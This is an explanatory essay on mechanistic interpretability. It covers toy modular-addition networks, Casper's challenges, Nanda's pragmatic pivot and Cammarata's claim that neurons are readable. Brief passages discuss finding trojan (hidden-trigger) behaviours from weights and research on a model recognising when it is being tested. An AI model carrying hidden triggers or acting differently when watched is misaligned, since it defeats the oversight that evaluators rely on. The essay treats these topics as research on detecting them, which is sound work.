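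Nanda and colleagues pointed out several of these limits in 2023. They wrote that they had studied small transformers on a simple task that a single circuit solves, whereas larger models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks. Their analysis took a lot of manual work, and their progress measures applied only to small networks on this one task. They thought researchers would have to automate the analysis and find measures that do not depend on the task before studying larger models this way.

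### What a known answer is good for

On small tasks, researchers can discover that a method has led them to a wrong explanation. Two teams reached incompatible explanations of the networks that combine permutations, and other researchers could resolve the disagreement because the networks were small enough to examine weight by weight. In a large model, the first explanation might have gone unchallenged.

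A method's failure on a small task is usually more informative than its success. If it identifies the wrong algorithm in a network with 512 hidden neurons, there is little reason to trust it in a network with millions. But a method that identifies the right algorithm may still fail in the larger network, where thousands of other mechanisms use the same weights. Exceptions include tools that need millions of varied examples, since doing badly on 12,769 inputs would not count against them elsewhere.

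Defenders of toy problems also value them for testing methods that are still too crude for large models. With a standard set of tasks, researchers can try new methods using few resources and drop the ones that fail. Researchers are still making such tasks. For example, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* is a monthly series of small trained networks whose algorithms readers have to work out. One network counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list.

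### Casper's objection and his two challenges

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued on a discussion forum, under the name scasper, that mechanistic interpretability research concentrated on problems that were too easy. He said researchers chose a simple task they already understood, then explained how a small network performed it. He complained of "unproductive work on toy problems" and criticised interpretability researchers in the AI safety community for failing to see that their work amounts to program synthesis, which means constructing a program that matches a given behaviour.

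The hard part of program synthesis is the search. If each step can be one of ten operations, there are 100,000 five-step programs and 10²⁰ twenty-step programs. An analyst who knows that a network adds modulo 113 can skip most of this search. The objection partly applies to Nanda's own discovery. He did not have the clock algorithm in mind beforehand, but he knew what the network was computing, so he could recognise the trigonometric identities when their terms appeared.

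Casper also sees a different use for the tools. In a May 2023 interview on AXRP, he said they could find and characterise dangerous behaviour on very unusual inputs. One of his examples was trojans, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Nanda's main network could not test this ability, because he and his colleagues could run every input. A small task could still test it if a researcher trained a network to add correctly except on a few secret pairs, then asked someone else to find those pairs from the weights alone.

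To make the problem harder, Casper published two trained networks and asked others to find the program that had produced their training labels. One was a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The other was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories and closely resembled the modular addition networks. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper reports that researchers solved both within a few months, the second "with some reservations".

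The reservations are about what counts as a solution. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* explains how the transformer sorts the pairs but does not recover Casper's program. It argues that recovering the program from this network is infeasible because the network had not learned it.

They had found a mechanism without choosing the task or knowing its rule, which answers part of Casper's complaint. Both networks were small, however, so this success is no evidence that the approach works at a larger scale. It also exposes an assumption behind the work on modular addition, that a network computes exactly the function it was trained on. This is true of a network that adds perfectly, so an analyst can use the function to guess the mechanism. Doing so can mislead the analyst when the network has learned a slightly different function. GPT-J has learned a different function even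 for ordinary addition, since many of its wrong answers are off by 10, and an explanation of how it adds has to cover those errors too.

### Doubts about the larger project

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a much broader objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They claim that mechanistic interpretability has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort, and they blame a flawed assumption at its foundation. They mention a decision Google DeepMind made in March 2025. Their newsletter describes it as giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability in general, but the article on the AI Frontiers website limits it to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list.

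One good reason for such doubts is that a large model needs a longer explanation. The explanation of Nanda's main network reduces about 227,000 weights to five frequencies, five coefficients and a formula, which is possible because modular addition has a one-line definition. A model that has learned the names of cities, the dates of battles and the spelling of several languages cannot have such a short explanation, because nobody can derive those facts from a simple rule.

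Researchers can learn something about a model's behaviour without explaining the whole model. Feucht and colleagues, for example, traced many of Llama's wrong answers about months to the conversion step that follows the addition. The finding is modest, and it came after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, but it explains a mistake the model makes.

Sparse autoencoders also looked better on small networks than they later did on large ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers found a combination of neurons that stood for "God" in a network with 512 neurons. When different teams later applied similar strategies to real language models, they produced different maps of the same model, and a feature that had seemed to mean "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion. For practical work such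 as detecting lies, these maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

### Nanda's change of strategy

Nanda has given up hope of understanding large models completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". A forum discussion, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of full understanding "hasn't really panned out". He does not expect researchers to understand a model well enough to give robust guarantees about it, but he thinks partial understanding is already useful for safety.

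In late 2025 his team at Google DeepMind made this a strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well, and it measures progress on proxy tasks that stand in for those problems. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new methods only when these fail.

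Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, the model's recognition that someone is testing it. Activation steering, a simple method that adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, had worked better in that work than more complex methods.

The strategy allows for exploratory projects, but the team suggests that they start in a setting that is likely to be useful, have a time limit, and end with a check on a proxy task. A project on modular addition would have trouble meeting the first requirement. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a fair point about research in general, but it doesn't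 show that studying small networks will lead to such a breakthrough.

### Cammarata's case that neurons are readable

Part of the pessimism about large models came from their neurons, which often seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for this.

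Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V-shapes, which both contain. He attributes most other neurons that seem to mix meanings to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

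He also blames InceptionV1's architecture for the fact that researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If he is right, interpretability researchers generalised too readily from one early network. The conditions behind a discouraging result from a test network need to be checked, just as they do for an encouraging result.

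Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the analyst includes. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

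In an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were judged interpretable. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from that project, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. Sampling error would shift this figure by only about four percentage points. But his tools and his standard for a single meaning also changed, so not all of the increase reflects better understanding.

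### Nanda's objections and the first tests

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of the examples are still polysemantic. He also worries that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does but can't easily be sure they understand all of it. Hindustan Times illustrates this worry with a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

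*NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that separates the conditions a neuron responds to, then groups similar ones into clusters. In one version of the system, neurons in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B had about five clusters each. One neuron, for example, could have a cluster for causes and another for the use of prepositions. This may not contradict Cammarata, who might count several related clusters as offshoots of one job. Researchers need to agree on how to count meanings before they can use the two figures to decide whether neurons have one meaning.

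*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, relies less on judgements of this kind. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Given a neuron's description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text.

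Tigges and colleagues then tested whether a description of a neuron could replace the neuron. They removed a neuron, simulated its strong activations from the description alone, and repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", but most of those they studied had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others.

Some independent evidence supports studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. This let them trace circuits of neurons without first training a second network.

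Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models.

| Model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
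|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons an analyst has to consider rises about twentyfold. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, or dense, models, though by as little as 1.4 times in one of them. In the model that Goodfire tested, Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts. The share is about 18% if the count includes another expert, which is always active and which they left untouched.

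Despite the post's title, these measurements do not refute Cammarata's main claim. A model could need 286,000 neurons for one token even if each neuron had a single clear function. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of the 90% estimate.

### What a list of neuron labels leaves out

Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, an analyst with a label for each one would still not know the algorithm, because an algorithm also specifies how the parts combine. For example, in the earlier calculation of 5 + 4 modulo 7, all eight neurons have frequency 1, and each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. Candidate 2, the right answer, scores 0.895.

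Swapping the output weights of the neurons with phases 135° and 180° makes the network give the wrong answer, because candidate 1 now scores 0.53 and candidate 2 only 0.45. Each neuron still responds to the same inputs and still adds a wave of frequency 1 to the logits. The label "frequency 1" therefore remains correct for all of them, and the labels alone are not enough to tell the working network from the broken one.

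Researchers agreed that most hidden neurons in modular addition networks follow a single frequency, but still disagreed about whether the networks used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Tigges and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by tracing how later neurons use each neuron's output. A short description in words still leaves out the exact strengths and phases that Nanda's formulas for neurons included.

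The number of combinations adds to the difficulty. If a model uses 286,000 neurons for one token, they form about 41 billion pairs, and Nanda's concern about neurons that matter only in combination applies to every pair. An analyst could ignore most pairs if the model's structure ruled them out, but can't tell which ones from the neurons' labels alone. The labels also leave out the attention heads, which bring the numbers together before the neurons can add them.

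Describing the algorithm also requires deciding which neurons belong to it. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still lack a clear account of what counts as a circuit or a computation in a neural network. Deciding which neurons to include was hardly an issue in Nanda's main network, where almost everything that remained after training contributed to the same addition. In Llama, the 28 neurons that add months also add ordinary numbers, and the model needs other parts of its network to read the question and convert 14 to February.
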